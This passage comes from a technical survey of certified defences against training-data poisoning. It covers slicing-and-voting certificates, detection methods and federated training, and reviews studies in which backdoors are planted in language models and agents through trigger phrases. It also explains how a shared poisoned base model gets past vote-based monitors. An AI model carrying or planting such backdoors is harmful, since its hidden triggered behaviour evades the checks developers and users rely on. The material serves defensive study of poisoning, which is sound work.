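All these certificates assume a limit on the number of poisoned examples, which is a weakness when an attacker can post thousands of pages as easily as ten. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, instead limit how long the attacker has had. Their method, Temporal Aggregation, slices data by date, as the 2008 sensors did, and assumes that attackers cannot backdate what they submit. An attack that began τ months ago can therefore affect only the latest τ monthly sub-models, however many examples it contains.

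Suppose 24 monthly sub-models classify a headline and an attack began eight months ago. If the 16 older sub-models vote 12 for politics and 4 for travel, then in the worst case all eight newer ones vote for travel, and the vote is tied at 12 each. Politics still wins if the tie-breaking rule favors it. A similar calculation covers attacks of limited duration that could have happened at any time.

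Wang and Feizi tested this on 191,939 HuffPost news headlines from 2012 to 2017, in 41 categories. With 24 monthly sub-models, the guarantee covered a sizeable share of test headlines against attacks that had started up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that had lasted up to 6 to 9 months.

Slicing also hardly reduced accuracy here. A model trained on only the latest month was 54.1% accurate, slightly better than one trained on the latest twelve (53.2%), because the news changes. For world news, the older data cut accuracy from 59% to 26%. A publisher that retrains monthly has to train only one new sub-model and can reuse the rest. The guarantee fails against the patient attacker who also defeated the time-sliced sensors, because someone who has been submitting poisoned data for two years has reached all 24 sub-models.

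### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Successive improvements to voting have each gained a few points, so voting may be close to the limit of what any defence can do. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes such a limit. Suppose the most data-efficient learning method needs n clean examples to classify a given input reliably. The conjecture is that with N training examples, no defence can tolerate more than N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. Beyond that, an attacker who knows how the clean data are distributed can reduce the defence to guessing.

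If one example in every n is poisoned, a batch of n examples contains one poisoned example on average, so a learner that needs n examples can't count on a clean batch.

Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for several idealised tasks, but not in general. In the easiest, the learner can already sort inputs perfectly into k groups and only has to learn each group's name, which takes on the order of k labelled examples. An attacker who corrupts a share of the data on the order of 1/k can swap two of the names, which defeats any learner. They also proved it for a task that is pure memorisation and for one in which each class forms a round cloud of points.

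If the conjecture is true, no defence can beat slicing and voting by more than a constant factor. Cutting N examples into slices of n gives N/n sub-models, each with just enough data to be useful. If 70% of them vote for the right class and 10% for the runner-up, the certificate is about 0.3 × N/n, which has the same form as the limit. For CIFAR-10 with n = 1,000, that means 50 sub-models and a certificate of 15 changes. The conjecture doesn't give the constant, so the true limit in this case could be 50 changes or 500.

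This suggests that learners that need less data could strengthen the vote. Wang and colleagues tested this by changing only the *data augmentation*, the random distortions that help a model learn more from a small training set. On CIFAR-10, their sub-models reached the old accuracy with half the data, and the vote could withstand attacks roughly twice as large. On traffic signs, it could withstand attacks more than three times as large. The large label-flip certificates fit the same pattern, because a sub-model that starts with good visual features needs very few labels.

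### The price on a larger dataset

Digits and traffic signs are easy to learn from small slices. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested DPA on a harder task, a version of ImageNet with 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The certificates in the table are the largest that a unanimous vote could give.

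| Slices | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of one sub-model | Largest possible certificate | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no slicing) | 52.53% | 52.53% | 0 | 5.3 hours |
| 3 | 35.92% | 32.88% | 1 | 3.7 hours |
| 4 | 32.06% | 24.02% | 2 | 3.3 hours |
| 7 | 25.96% | 18.56% | 3 | 3.0 hours |
| 9 | 23.57% | 15.40% | 4 | 2.9 hours |
| 16 | 18.29% | 10.93% | 8 | 2.9 hours |

Splitting the training data into three slices lowers accuracy by almost 17 percentage points, and the guarantee that an answer won't change covers at most one inserted or deleted training image. With 16 slices, accuracy falls by 34 points and the guarantee covers at most eight such changes in a training set of 1.28 million images. Few operators would accept either trade-off. The loss is smaller on a coarser task, in which an answer counts as right if the true class is among the top 100 guesses. On that task,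 16 slices lower accuracy from 97% to 83%.

Computation was a lesser problem. A network's computation grows with the square of the width of its layers, so Wang and Feizi divided the width by √k, which makes k narrow networks need about as much computation as one wide one. Training was faster than for the single model, but classifying 50,000 images took 119 seconds with 16 sub-models, against 15 seconds with the single network, because much of the running time of such narrow networks goes to the final 1,000-class layer, which shrinks less. Most of the lost accuracy comes from the small slices rather than the narrowing, since a single network as narrow as those in the four-slice vote still scored 50.7% when trained on all the data.

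Voting didn't make up for weak sub-models here as it had on MNIST. Wang and Feizi therefore recommend choosing the number of slices by the *data-to-complexity ratio*, the size of the dataset divided by the number of examples a model needs to approach the desired accuracy. This ratio is the N/n of the Lethal Dose Conjecture. If a task takes 100,000 examples to learn, a dataset of a million allows about ten slices. A developer can estimate the ratio by training one model on a small fraction of the data, without building the whole group.

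The same study shows that slicing can defend against attacks far larger than the certificates cover. Wang and Feizi planted a backdoor by pasting a black 16-by-16 square on some training images and relabelling them as one chosen class. With 32 poisoned images, the trigger worked on 70% of test images for the single model but only 23% with 16 slices, even though no certificate could cover more than eight poisoned images. With a single black pixel as the trigger and 1,281 poisoned images, the success rate fell from 67% for the single model to 15% with three slices and 2% with seven.

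They attribute this to *poisoning overfitting*, in which an attack becomes less successful as the training set shrinks, even if the poisoned share stays the same. A backdoor has to generalise like anything else a model learns. A network can learn from a thousand examples that a black pixel means the chosen class, but with a few dozen it may only memorise those images, and then the pixel has no effect on a new one. The same dilution makes random slicing work in the earlier toy example, and it has the same limit here. When 1,281 images carried the large square, the attack succeeded 99% of the time whether or not the data was split into 16 slices.

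### Certificates in 2026

DPA's proof assumes that a single poisoned example can change a sub-model's answer, which is usually far too pessimistic when slices are large. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, replace this assumption with a calculation. They compute how many label flips it would take to change each sub-model's answer to each other class, then find the set of sub-models that would change the vote with the fewest flips. Suppose ten sub-models all agree, each takes 20 flips to change, and a tie keeps the original answer. An attacker then has to change six sub-models, so the vote is certified against 119 flips, where DPA would certify 5.

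With this method, splitting CIFAR-10 into ten slices gave a median certificate of 219 label flips, compared with 173 for 1,000 slices. On MNIST, the median was 356 with 12 slices and 82 with 1,200. A single model trained on all the data did better still in several comparisons. In distinguishing the digits 1 and 7, for example, it was correct and certified on nearly 80% of test images at an attack size where the best vote was certified on none.

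These results are evidence against the idea that strong guarantees need many slices, but they cover only label flips, and the exact calculation applies to infinitely wide networks, which ordinary networks only approximate. Using few slices worked better with strongly regularised models, whose predictions are hard to change because they fit individual labels loosely, but more slices still helped when regularisation was weak. The figure of 219 is also not a record, since Levine and Feizi had reached 392 with a different learner in 2020.

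Mohgaonkar and colleagues still describe slicing and voting as the state-of-the-art defense against inserted and deleted images. Progress has been slow. The 2020 method certified half of CIFAR-10's test images against 9 changes to the training set. The run-off with 16 copies per slice raises that number to between 10 and 15, and the doubtful 32-copy result would raise it to 18, or 0.036% of the training set.

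Some datasets have too few labels to slice well. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* applies the method to Cora-ML, a citation network of research papers in seven subjects. Splitting the labels into 80 slices lowered accuracy from 79% to about 40%. With 281 slices, each sub-model has only four labelled papers on average, fewer than the number of subjects. The proposed remedy is for each sub-model to use the labelled papers in its own slice to guess labels for others, then train on those guesses. The certificate remains valid because a poisoned label still affects only one slice.

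### Whether the margin can serve as an alarm

A certificate is normally computed from clean data and applies to an attack that might happen, but it can also apply to one that already has. Wang and Feizi point out, for Temporal Aggregation, that if an attack can turn dataset A into dataset B, an attack of the same size can turn B back into A. The argument also works for counts of examples. If a vote on possibly poisoned data has a certificate of 40, either the attacker made more than 40 changes or the answer is the one that clean data would have given.

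A wide margin therefore limits what a small attack could have done, but it doesn't show that the data are clean. An attacker who has made 240 of 250 sub-models vote for the same wrong answer produces a margin of 230 and a certificate of about 115 for that answer. The theorem still holds, because the attacker must have made far more than 115 changes. An operator who sees only the votes can't tell this case from an easy image.

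Narrow margins are no more informative, because hard images produce them without any attack. With 50 slices of clean CIFAR-10 data, the vote classifies 70% of test images correctly but certifies fewer than half against ten changes to the training data. At least 20% of test images are therefore classified correctly by a margin of 20 votes or less, and an alarm set at that margin would falsely flag all of them.

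Counting dissenting sub-models doesn't reveal poisoning either. With clean MNIST data split into 1,200 slices, the average sub-model is wrong 23% of the time, so about 276 of them give a wrong answer on a typical image. If ten poisoned images caused ten more sub-models to answer wrongly, the increase would go unnoticed. Even if a sub-model did stand out, that would identify only its slice, not the poisoned images in it. If the data were sliced by date, an attack would show up as a run of consecutive months whose sub-models dissent together, but ordinary news would produce such runs too, because most categories in the HuffPost data appear in only some of the months.

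*RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves a different kind of theorem, one that certifies detection by giving conditions under which a test will flag a poisoned training image. The method trains a single model on the suspect data, without slicing it, briefly but long enough for the model to learn any backdoor. It then adds random noise to each training image a few times and records how far the model's class probabilities move. A trigger that works reliably keeps the prediction stable, so the probabilities tend to move less for poisoned images than for clean ones. The method flags every image whose probabilities move less than a threshold set from a small collection of images known to be clean.

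The detection guarantee applies to triggers above a certain size:

size of trigger ≥ σ · ( Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q) )

A trigger's size is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, so turning one pixel of a greyscale image from black to white has size 1. The noise has standard deviation σ, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. The model assigns probability p to the attacker's class when the trigger is present. The score ζ is the most that a poisoned image's probabilities move on average under noise, and q is an upper bound on the chance that the model picks the attacker's class for a noisy image without the trigger. With σ = 1, p = 1, ζ = 0.5 and q = 0.2, the trigger must have size at least 0.84. The defender has to estimate these quantities, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the estimates.

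A separate theorem limits the false alarm rate to about 6%, given 100 clean images and the settings that Lin and colleagues chose. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, the method detected 90% to 99.9% of poisoned images, but the false alarm rate ranged from 5.9% to 29.6%, depending on how unequal the class sizes were. Rates far above 6% imply that one of the theorem's assumptions failed, possibly the assumption that the known clean images behave like the clean images under inspection. The model has trained on the images under inspection, which may make its predictions on them unusually stable.

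Even a 5.9% false-positive rate would flag about 2,900 clean images in a set of 50,000 that contained 150 poisoned ones. The list would be useless to a person investigating the images, but a developer might delete all the flagged ones and train on the rest.

This kind of detection also depends on what the poison looks like, while DPA's certificate doesn't. Lin and colleagues tried a fainter trigger and poisoned 10% of the data to compensate. Detection was 99.7% when the classes were equal in size, but 46.5% when the largest class was 200 times the size of the smallest. Their guarantee doesn't cover attacks with several triggers or several target classes, or poison without a trigger. DPA's certificate covers all of these, up to the certified number of changes, but DPA doesn't detect them.

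## Language models fine-tuned on hundreds of shards

Each certificate for an image classifier covers a single label, but a language model produces a sequence of *tokens* (words or pieces of words), choosing each one based on the prompt and the tokens before it. In February 2026, Mihnea Ghitu and Matthew Wicker adapted slicing and voting to this kind of output in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. They fine-tuned up to 500 sub-models, each on its own slice of the data, and had them vote on what to write.

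### Stability and validity

An answer can't be certified by treating each token as a separate classification with its own vote margin, because each token depends on the ones before it. Suppose the first token is certified against two changes to the training data and the third against nine. An attacker who makes three changes may be able to replace the first token. The sub-models would then choose the third token after reading different text, so its original vote margin would no longer apply.

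Another difficulty is that most changes to a text are harmless. Starting some cleaning advice with "To" instead of "You" harms nobody, but a classifier's certificate counts any change as a failure. Ghitu and Wicker therefore define two properties. An answer has *stability* against k changes to the training data if no attack of that size can alter any of its tokens. It has *validity* if no attack of that size can make the model produce a particular harmful output, even if the attack could alter the answer in other ways. Stability suits a laboratory protocol, in which 2.3 grams of a reagent must not become 2.2. Validity is a better fit for the cleaning advice, since its wording can vary as long as it never tells the reader to mix bleach with ammonia. Validity requires someone to list the harmful outputs in advance.

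Suppose 20 sub-models vote on the next token, and four candidates receive 10, 6, 3 and 1 votes. As with the image classifiers, each poisoned example can move at most one vote. Moving two votes from the leader to the runner-up ties them at 8, and moving a third makes the runner-up win 9 to 7. The winning token is stable against only one or two poisoned examples, depending on the tie-breaking rule.

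Now suppose the only harmful candidate, the attacker's target, is the one with a single vote. The attacker needs the fewest changes if each vote is taken from whichever rival is ahead. The first four come from the leader, which leaves the rivals with 6, 6 and 3 and the target with 5. A fifth vote raises the target to 6, but one rival still has 6. A sixth gives the target 7 against 5, 5 and 3. Forcing this token therefore takes six changes, twice as many as it takes to change the winning token at all. Ghitu and Wicker's method, *Targeted Partition Aggregation*, performs this calculation for each harmful token. The *radius* is their name for the smallest number of changes that could succeed.

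### From one token to a whole answer

The *sequential* certificate accounts for the dependence between tokens. All the sub-models vote on the first token, add the winner to their text, vote on the second, and so on. The radius of the whole answer is the smallest radius among its tokens. If three tokens have radii of 8, 5 and 7, an attack of size four can't change the first token, so the second vote starts from the same text. For the same reason, the attack can't change the second token or the third.

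For validity, Ghitu and Wicker give the sub-models the beginning of the harmful phrase and calculate how many changes would make the phrase's next token win the vote. They repeat this for each token in the phrase and again take the smallest radius. This is more cautious than necessary. The largest radius would also be a valid lower bound, because an attacker who wants the whole phrase has to win every vote.

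Voting on every token is slow, because no sub-model can continue until all of them have voted. In the *phrase-level* certificate, each sub-model writes several tokens alone, and the group then votes on the phrase as if it were one token. Two sub-models whose phrases differ by a single word count as disagreeing, so longer phrases split the vote and shrink the margin. With phrases of five tokens, the validity guarantees were similar to the token-by-token ones and took about a fifth of the computation. The guarantees grew larger for later phrases, but mainly because the sub-models tended to give stock refusals such as "I can't help with that", which are easy to agree on.

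The *multi-turn* certificate covers several answers together. If a user asks "Are you sure?", the attacker has to make the model repeat the false answer in its second reply, using the same poisoned data. Ghitu and Wicker use an optimisation program to find the placement of K changes among the slices that would overturn the most answers. The certificate guarantees that at least the remaining number of answers survive, but it doesn't identify which ones. It also counts an attack as defeated if the harmful answer appears in the first reply but not in the second, although a user might act on the first reply immediately.

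### Five hundred sub-models choosing tools

The largest test concerned software agents that call external tools, for example to look up a record or transfer money. Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 training examples involving 150 tools into 500 slices of 100. They fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about a billion parameters, on each slice. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The group of models had to choose the correct tool, and every other valid tool call counted as a harmful output.

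| Method | Accuracy | Median radius | Time per request on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | 40% | none | 0.3 seconds |
| 500 sub-models, all layers adapted | 67% | 249 | 150 seconds |
| 500 sub-models, last three layers adapted | 54% | 163 | about 25 seconds |

A radius of 249 is 0.5% of the training data and almost the most that 500 votes allow. In the image experiments, a CIFAR-10 sub-model trained on 200 pictures was right only about a third of the time. The language sub-models were useful after training on 100 examples each, because they started from a model that could already read and follow instructions. But Ghitu and Wicker did not also fine-tune one model on all 50,000 examples, so the gain from 40% to 67% doesn't show how much slicing the data reduced accuracy.

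The median radius may be too high. The formula printed in the paper gives roughly the total number of votes the target needs to win, but the attacker only has to supply the votes the target doesn't already have. The two numbers are the same for a target that starts with no votes, but they can differ widely for a strong runner-up. If 300 sub-models choose one tool and 200 choose another, moving 51 votes changes the winner, whereas the printed formula gives 250. If the experiment used that formula, the median could be 249 even if the sub-models were badly split. The paper's multi-turn formula does subtract the target's existing votes, so the code may well be correct.

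A request takes 500 times as long as it would with a single model because 500 sub-models process it one after another. Enough hardware running in parallel would bring the wait back to 0.3 seconds, but each request would still use 500 times the computation. Adapting only the last three of the model's 16 layers reduces this, because the first 13 are then identical in every sub-model and the system can run them once for the whole group. Training takes comparatively little computation because each example goes to only one sub-model. Ghitu and Wicker trained and deployed all 500 in under two hours on one GPU.

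The paper also sketches an assistant that would show its user these radii. Before transferring money, it might mark the payee's name as secure and the amount as insecure, so that the user checks the amount. This would use the vote margin as a warning, with the same weakness as for images. The paper doesn't measure how often such warnings would be false.

### Preference data in twenty slices

Developers often train a language model on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. Ghitu and Wicker split a dataset of such preferences published by the AI company Anthropic into 20 slices and trained sub-models from three base models of one to four billion parameters. The table gives the range across the three base models. The run-off is the two-round vote developed for image classifiers.

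| Share of test prompts with a guarantee for the first token | 1 change | 5 changes | 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token stays the same, simple vote | 86–95% | 45–70% | 10–46% |
| Token stays the same, run-off | 100% | 91–96% | 42–62% |
| Token is not the harmful one, prompts certified singly | 100% | 96–99% | 26–55% |
| Token is not the harmful one, prompts certified in batches of 100 | 100% | 100% | 93–99% |

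Stability is guaranteed only for the first few tokens of an answer. Against one change, the simple vote guaranteed about six tokens on average and the run-off about eight. Against nine changes, neither guaranteed much more than one. Validity lasts longer, for 20 to 25 tokens against one change and 8 or 9 against nine.

Certifying prompts in batches keeps the validity guarantee above 21 tokens even against nine changes, but the guarantee applies to the batch as a whole. At least 93 of every 100 prompts are safe if the attacker tries to spoil the whole batch. An attacker targeting one prompt can use all nine changes on it, and the batch certificate does not protect that prompt. The batches consisted of separate prompts, so the test did not measure how well the certificate works in a real conversation.

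With 20 sub-models, no certificate for a single prompt can cover many more than nine changes, however large the dataset is. Ghitu and Wicker also tested an attack far above that limit. They poisoned about 10% of the preference data so that a prompt ending in "What do you think?" would make the model bring up a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration. They measured success by how much more often the subject came up than with a model trained on clean data.

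The vote reduced the attack's success in all 24 combinations of model, subject and sampling temperature. For the one-billion-parameter OLMo model and Tesla, success fell from 48.9% with a single model to 5.7% with the vote. For Qwen1.5-4B and immigration, it fell from 40.5% to 2.9%. The attack was already less successful on Gemma2-2B, where the vote reduced its success rate for immigration from 3.3% to 0.4%.

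No certificate explains these reductions, because every slice contained poison. Dilution is one likely cause, since each sub-model received a twentieth of the poisoned examples. Each sub-model also trained for only 250 steps, against 5,000 for the single model, so it may have learned less of everything in the data, including what the developer wanted it to learn. Voting on each token may also suppress anything the sub-models output only occasionally. The experiment doesn't separate these effects.

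Ghitu and Wicker conclude that fine-tuning on example answers is more secure than training on preferences. Their evidence is thin because their two main tests differed in task and number of slices as well as training method.

### Slicing the words instead of the examples

An attacker who can poison 10% of the data defeats any certificate that counts examples. An earlier method for text classifiers, *TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023), avoided this problem by counting the words in the trigger instead. It used a hash to assign every word in the vocabulary to one of three to nine groups. It then split each training sentence into pieces, one for each group, and gave every piece the label of the whole sentence. Each sub-model trained on all the sentences but saw only the words in its own group.

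A one-word trigger can therefore reach only one sub-model, even if the attacker puts it in thousands of sentences. Within each piece, the method sorts the words into a fixed order, so an attacker can't use sentence structure as the trigger either. The system cuts up a new sentence the same way before the sub-models vote. With seven groups and a unanimous vote, a trigger of up to three words can't change the result, but four words could corrupt four of the seven sub-models.

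Pei and colleagues compared slicing by word with slicing by example on three tasks, using a one-word trigger in 10% of the training texts. Slicing by word certified correct answers for 36% of test sentences in judging film reviews, 60% in spotting toxic posts and 75% in sorting news by topic. Slicing by example certified none. Even at a poisoning rate of 1%, the toxic-post dataset contained 58 poisoned texts, so slicing by example would have needed at least 116 slices of about 50 texts each.

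Each sub-model sees only a scrambled fraction of each sentence, which lowers accuracy. On toxic posts with 10% of the training texts poisoned, the vote of seven sub-models was 76% accurate on sentences without the trigger, compared with 97% for an ordinary classifier. The guarantee covers only the trigger's effect, so if the attacker has mislabelled many training texts, the wrong labels still lower the accuracy of every sub-model. With a three-word trigger, the certified share of toxic-post sentences fell to 12%.

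Pei and colleagues therefore also tried a version that gives the sub-models whole sentences at test time and separates only suspicious words during training. This version has no certificate. It cut the success rate of a one-word trigger on toxic posts from 99.8% to 12% and kept accuracy at 91%, but an attack based on sentence structure still worked 44% of the time.

Slicing by word is difficult to apply to a model that generates text, because a sub-model with only a seventh of the vocabulary can't produce normal sentences. But the approach shows that the limit on an attacker doesn't have to be a number of poisoned examples. If the data is sliced by something the attacker can't easily vary, such as the trigger, the amount of poison no longer matters.

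### A poisoned base model reaches every slice

*TextGuard* and Targeted Partition Aggregation do not cover attacks on the pretrained model that their sub-models start from. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) found that a variant of slicing and voting was the best of several defences for text classifiers, though it required a lot of computation. It did not test attacks on pretrained weights either.

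The main limit of the method for language models is that the sub-models share a base model. All 500 in the tool-calling test are copies of one base model with small additions. If that base model has a backdoor and fine-tuning doesn't remove it, all 500 will give the attacker's answer when the trigger appears. The vote will be unanimous, so a monitor that compares the sub-models will find no disagreement, and the certificate will have its maximum value. The certificate will also be correct, because no small change to the *fine-tuning* data could have altered the answer.

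Such backdoors can survive fine-tuning. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on text containing a small share of poisoned documents, then turned them into software agents using only clean data. The backdoor survived every later stage of training and was strongest in the largest model. The poisoned models did as well as unpoisoned ones on ordinary tests.

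The strong results required about half a million poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the training text. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the behaviour appeared on only 1.4% of the test prompts, in a single training run, even though Hu and colleagues gave the model 32 attempts at each prompt. Souly and colleagues, whose attacks were much smaller, found that their pretraining backdoors did not persist through later training. A developer who fine-tunes someone else's model can't assume that a backdoor will disappear, but the smallest successful attacks on pretraining may not last.

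### How many poisoned documents a model needs

If the pretraining data were sliced as well, the models would no longer share a base model. Whether that would help depends on how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a behaviour in one model. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on ordinary text mixed with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which were meant to make the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

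The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and at none with 100. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the largest and 0.0035% for the smallest. Models of every size also learned the backdoor at about the same stage of training, after processing a similar number of poisoned documents. Further training on clean text weakened a different backdoor only slowly.

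The same pattern held when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) likewise found that whether a fine-tuned agent learned a planted behaviour depended on the number of poisoned examples. No agent learned it with fewer than 750.

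The number of poisoned documents needed to plant a given behaviour stays nearly constant across amounts of clean data, but it differs between behaviours, from about 250 for gibberish to far more for the agents that Hu and colleagues built. This pattern applies to planted behaviours, not to general damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) models how much worse a language model becomes at predicting clean text as a function of the poisoned share of its training data.

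### Inferences for slices of pretraining data

None of these studies pretrained a group of sub-models on separate slices, so applying their results to such a group requires inference. Suppose a developer splits about 260 billion tokens, enough text for a model of 13 billion parameters, into ten random slices. Each slice would contain about 25 of an attacker's 250 documents. Since 100 documents were too few to teach the behaviour to any model that Souly and colleagues trained, none of the ten sub-models should learn it.

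The attacker would need up to 2,500 documents to poison all ten sub-models. With 1,000 to 2,500 documents, each slice would contain 100 to 250 of them, and nobody has measured the outcome in that range. Some sub-models might learn the behaviour while others did not. Above that range, all ten should learn it.

The defence therefore multiplies the attacker's work by about ten, which is a small obstacle for someone who can publish pages automatically. The burden on the developer is much larger, because ten models, each a tenth of the size, would replace one. Each slice has 26 billion tokens, enough for a model of 1.3 billion parameters by the rule of thumb that Souly and colleagues followed, about 20 tokens per parameter. With 100 slices, the attacker would need up to 25,000 documents and each sub-model would have 130 million parameters. Random slicing looks like a poor choice for pretraining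 but a better one for fine-tuning, where even a small slice can teach a capable base model something useful.

**Slices by source** should concentrate the attack, as in the toy example. If all 250 documents came from one website, the sub-model trained on that website should learn the backdoor about as easily as a model trained on everything, because the amount of clean text hardly matters. The developer would still have to test an input containing the trigger to see the disagreement, since the sub-models would differ no more than usual on other inputs.

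An attacker who knew about the slices could place 250 documents in each of them. That takes the same 2,500 documents as before, but spread across ten separate groups of sources. The added difficulty depends on the sources, since posting on ten open forums is much easier than getting text into ten edited publications. Copying between websites would also weaken the separation, because a poisoned page that other sites republish would end up in several slices.

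All of this assumes that poison has the same effect in a slice as in the whole dataset. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where it doesn't. They instructed a language model to answer in German, had it generate lists of numbers, and attached the lists to prompts from a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these examples, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists for users with other names or no name to the fine-tuning data, the resulting model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

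Longer training on the 5,000 examples alone did not produce the effect. Clarke and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on the poisoned lists can't tell whether the odd behaviour belongs to the task or to the name, since the two always occur together. Clean lists without the name resolve the ambiguity. In their simple regression model, the share of the behaviour that passes to the student is

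L = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + q·m)),

where n is the number of poisoned examples and m the number of clean ones. The value q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the name. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76. If the clean examples are unrelated to the poisoned ones, q is 0 and adding them has no effect.

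Slicing by source can therefore give false reassurance. If one source supplies only poisoned examples, the sub-model trained on it may behave normally, and so may all the others. A model trained on the combined data could still have the backdoor, because the other sources would provide the contrast. This matters most to a developer who uses the sub-models only to inspect the data and then trains the real model on all of it, as the operators of the network sensors did. It matters less to a developer who deploys the sub-models and takes a vote, because that developer never combines the data.

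The effect may be uncommon in pretraining, because a website with 250 poisoned pages would also have thousands of similar ordinary pages to provide the contrast. Clarke and colleagues worked with two small language models and an image classifier, and did not test pretraining. One of their language models also learned the German behaviour without clean lists once it had about 50,000 poisoned ones. A developer worried about the effect could add the same trusted text, similar to the material under inspection, to every slice. The slices would then overlap, but only in text that the attacker could not have written.

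## Devices that train separate models and compare them

In *federated training*, the data is already divided by source because it stays on the phones, hospital computers or sensors that collected it, so the developer doesn't have to decide where one source ends and the next begins. A server sends the current model to many devices. Each device trains the model further on its own data and returns an *update*, the resulting change in the model's parameters. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the current model, and starts another round.

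The server doesn't receive the training data, so it can't check for poisoned examples directly. It can only look for updates, or models built from them, that differ from the rest. Updates from devices without poisoned data also differ, because a nurse's phone and a teenager's phone, for example, hold different text.

### Devices that test each other's updates

*Shielding Collaborative Learning* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2019) describes an early scheme in which the devices check one another's updates. In one configuration, the server averages 50 updates in ten groups of five and sends each group's average to three devices that did not contribute to it. Those devices test the resulting model on their own data and report whether it works for each class. One bad report halves the group's weight in the new global model, and two remove the group. Malicious devices can send false reports, but if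 ten in every 100 devices are malicious, the chance that all three testers of a poisoned group are malicious is below one in a thousand.

A device with only cat pictures can't test whether a model recognises trucks. Each device therefore reports to the server which classes it has enough examples of, and the server assigns tests accordingly. As a result, few devices test models on rare classes.

The tests also detect only attacks that reduce accuracy on honest devices' data. An attacker usually has to magnify a poisoned update for it to survive averaging, and Zhao and colleagues relied on the resulting damage to ordinary accuracy. They did not consider backdoors triggered by pixel patterns.

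### Several models trained by changing groups

*Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* (Behfar and Mortier, 2026) describes a server that keeps several copies of a small language model. In each round, the server picks a random group of devices for each copy and applies only that group's updates to it. The server then compares the copies' parameters and their losses on a fixed set of prompts. If one copy diverges, the server traces the problem to the devices that recently trained it, and can exclude them or restore an earlier version of the copy.

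The method suits devices that are often offline, because comparing copies doesn't require a history of each device's updates. Many detectors keep such a history, but a device that joins one round in five supplies only about four updates in 20 rounds.

This is random slicing with the slices redrawn every round. Over many rounds, all the copies train on roughly the same population of devices, and they differ mainly by chance.

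### How far apart poisoning pushes the copies

Behfar and Mortier calculate the expected distance between two copies after one round from the same starting point. An honest device's update is g plus random noise with total variance V_h. A malicious device's update is g + b plus noise with total variance V_m, so b is the push that the attacker adds. If a share p of devices is malicious, and each copy moves by η times the average of n random updates, the expected squared distance between the copies is

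(2η²/n) · ( p(1 − p)‖b‖² + p·V_m + (1 − p)·V_h ),

where ‖b‖ is the length of b.

To derive this, note that the average update across all devices is g + pb. Apart from noise, an honest device differs from that average by −pb and a malicious one by (1 − p)b. Squaring these differences and weighting them by the share of each kind of device gives

(1 − p)p²‖b‖² + p(1 − p)²‖b‖² = p(1 − p)‖b‖².

The noise adds p·V_m + (1 − p)·V_h to the variance. Averaging n updates divides the variance by n, taking the difference of two independent averages doubles it, and scaling by the step size η multiplies it by η².

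The poisoning term is largest when half the devices are malicious and vanishes as the malicious share p approaches 1. It is 0.0475‖b‖² whether 5% or 95% of devices are malicious. When nearly all the devices shift their copies in the same direction, the shift adds little difference between the copies, just as the network sensors agreed about an attack present in every slice.

The comparison misses most of the damage even when p is small. Poisoning moves both copies by pb on average, and this shared drift cancels when the server subtracts one copy from the other. The remaining difference arises when one group happens to include more malicious devices than the other. Behfar and Mortier note that its contribution to the squared distance grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The squared shared drift grows with the square of that number if honest training doesn't pull the copies back. With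 p = 0.05, n = 20 and η = 1, poisoning adds 0.00475‖b‖² to the squared distance in the first round, when the squared drift is 0.0025‖b‖². After 100 rounds, the figures are 0.475‖b‖² and 25‖b‖².

Behfar and Mortier also suggest that smaller groups make detection easier. The poisoning term does grow as n falls, but so does the ordinary variation between honest devices, which gives a clean system an expected squared distance of 2η²V_h/n. If malicious updates are as noisy as honest ones, the ratio of the poisoned distance to the clean one is

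1 + p(1 − p)‖b‖²/V_h,

which doesn't depend on n. With 5% malicious devices, a push as large as the typical honest deviation, √V_h, raises the expected squared distance by less than 5%. Doubling it would take a push about 4.6 times that deviation, which a server could probably notice in the individual updates.

Poisoning can even bring the copies closer. If the attackers all send the same update, V_m is 0, and the expected distance falls whenever (1 − p)‖b‖² is less than V_h.

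### Results for three copies

Behfar and Mortier simulated 100 devices on one workstation. Their main comparison used three copies of the model. Each device trained on a selection from about ten sentence starters, such as "Once upon a time". Malicious devices added a trigger phrase, such as one about pressing a red button.

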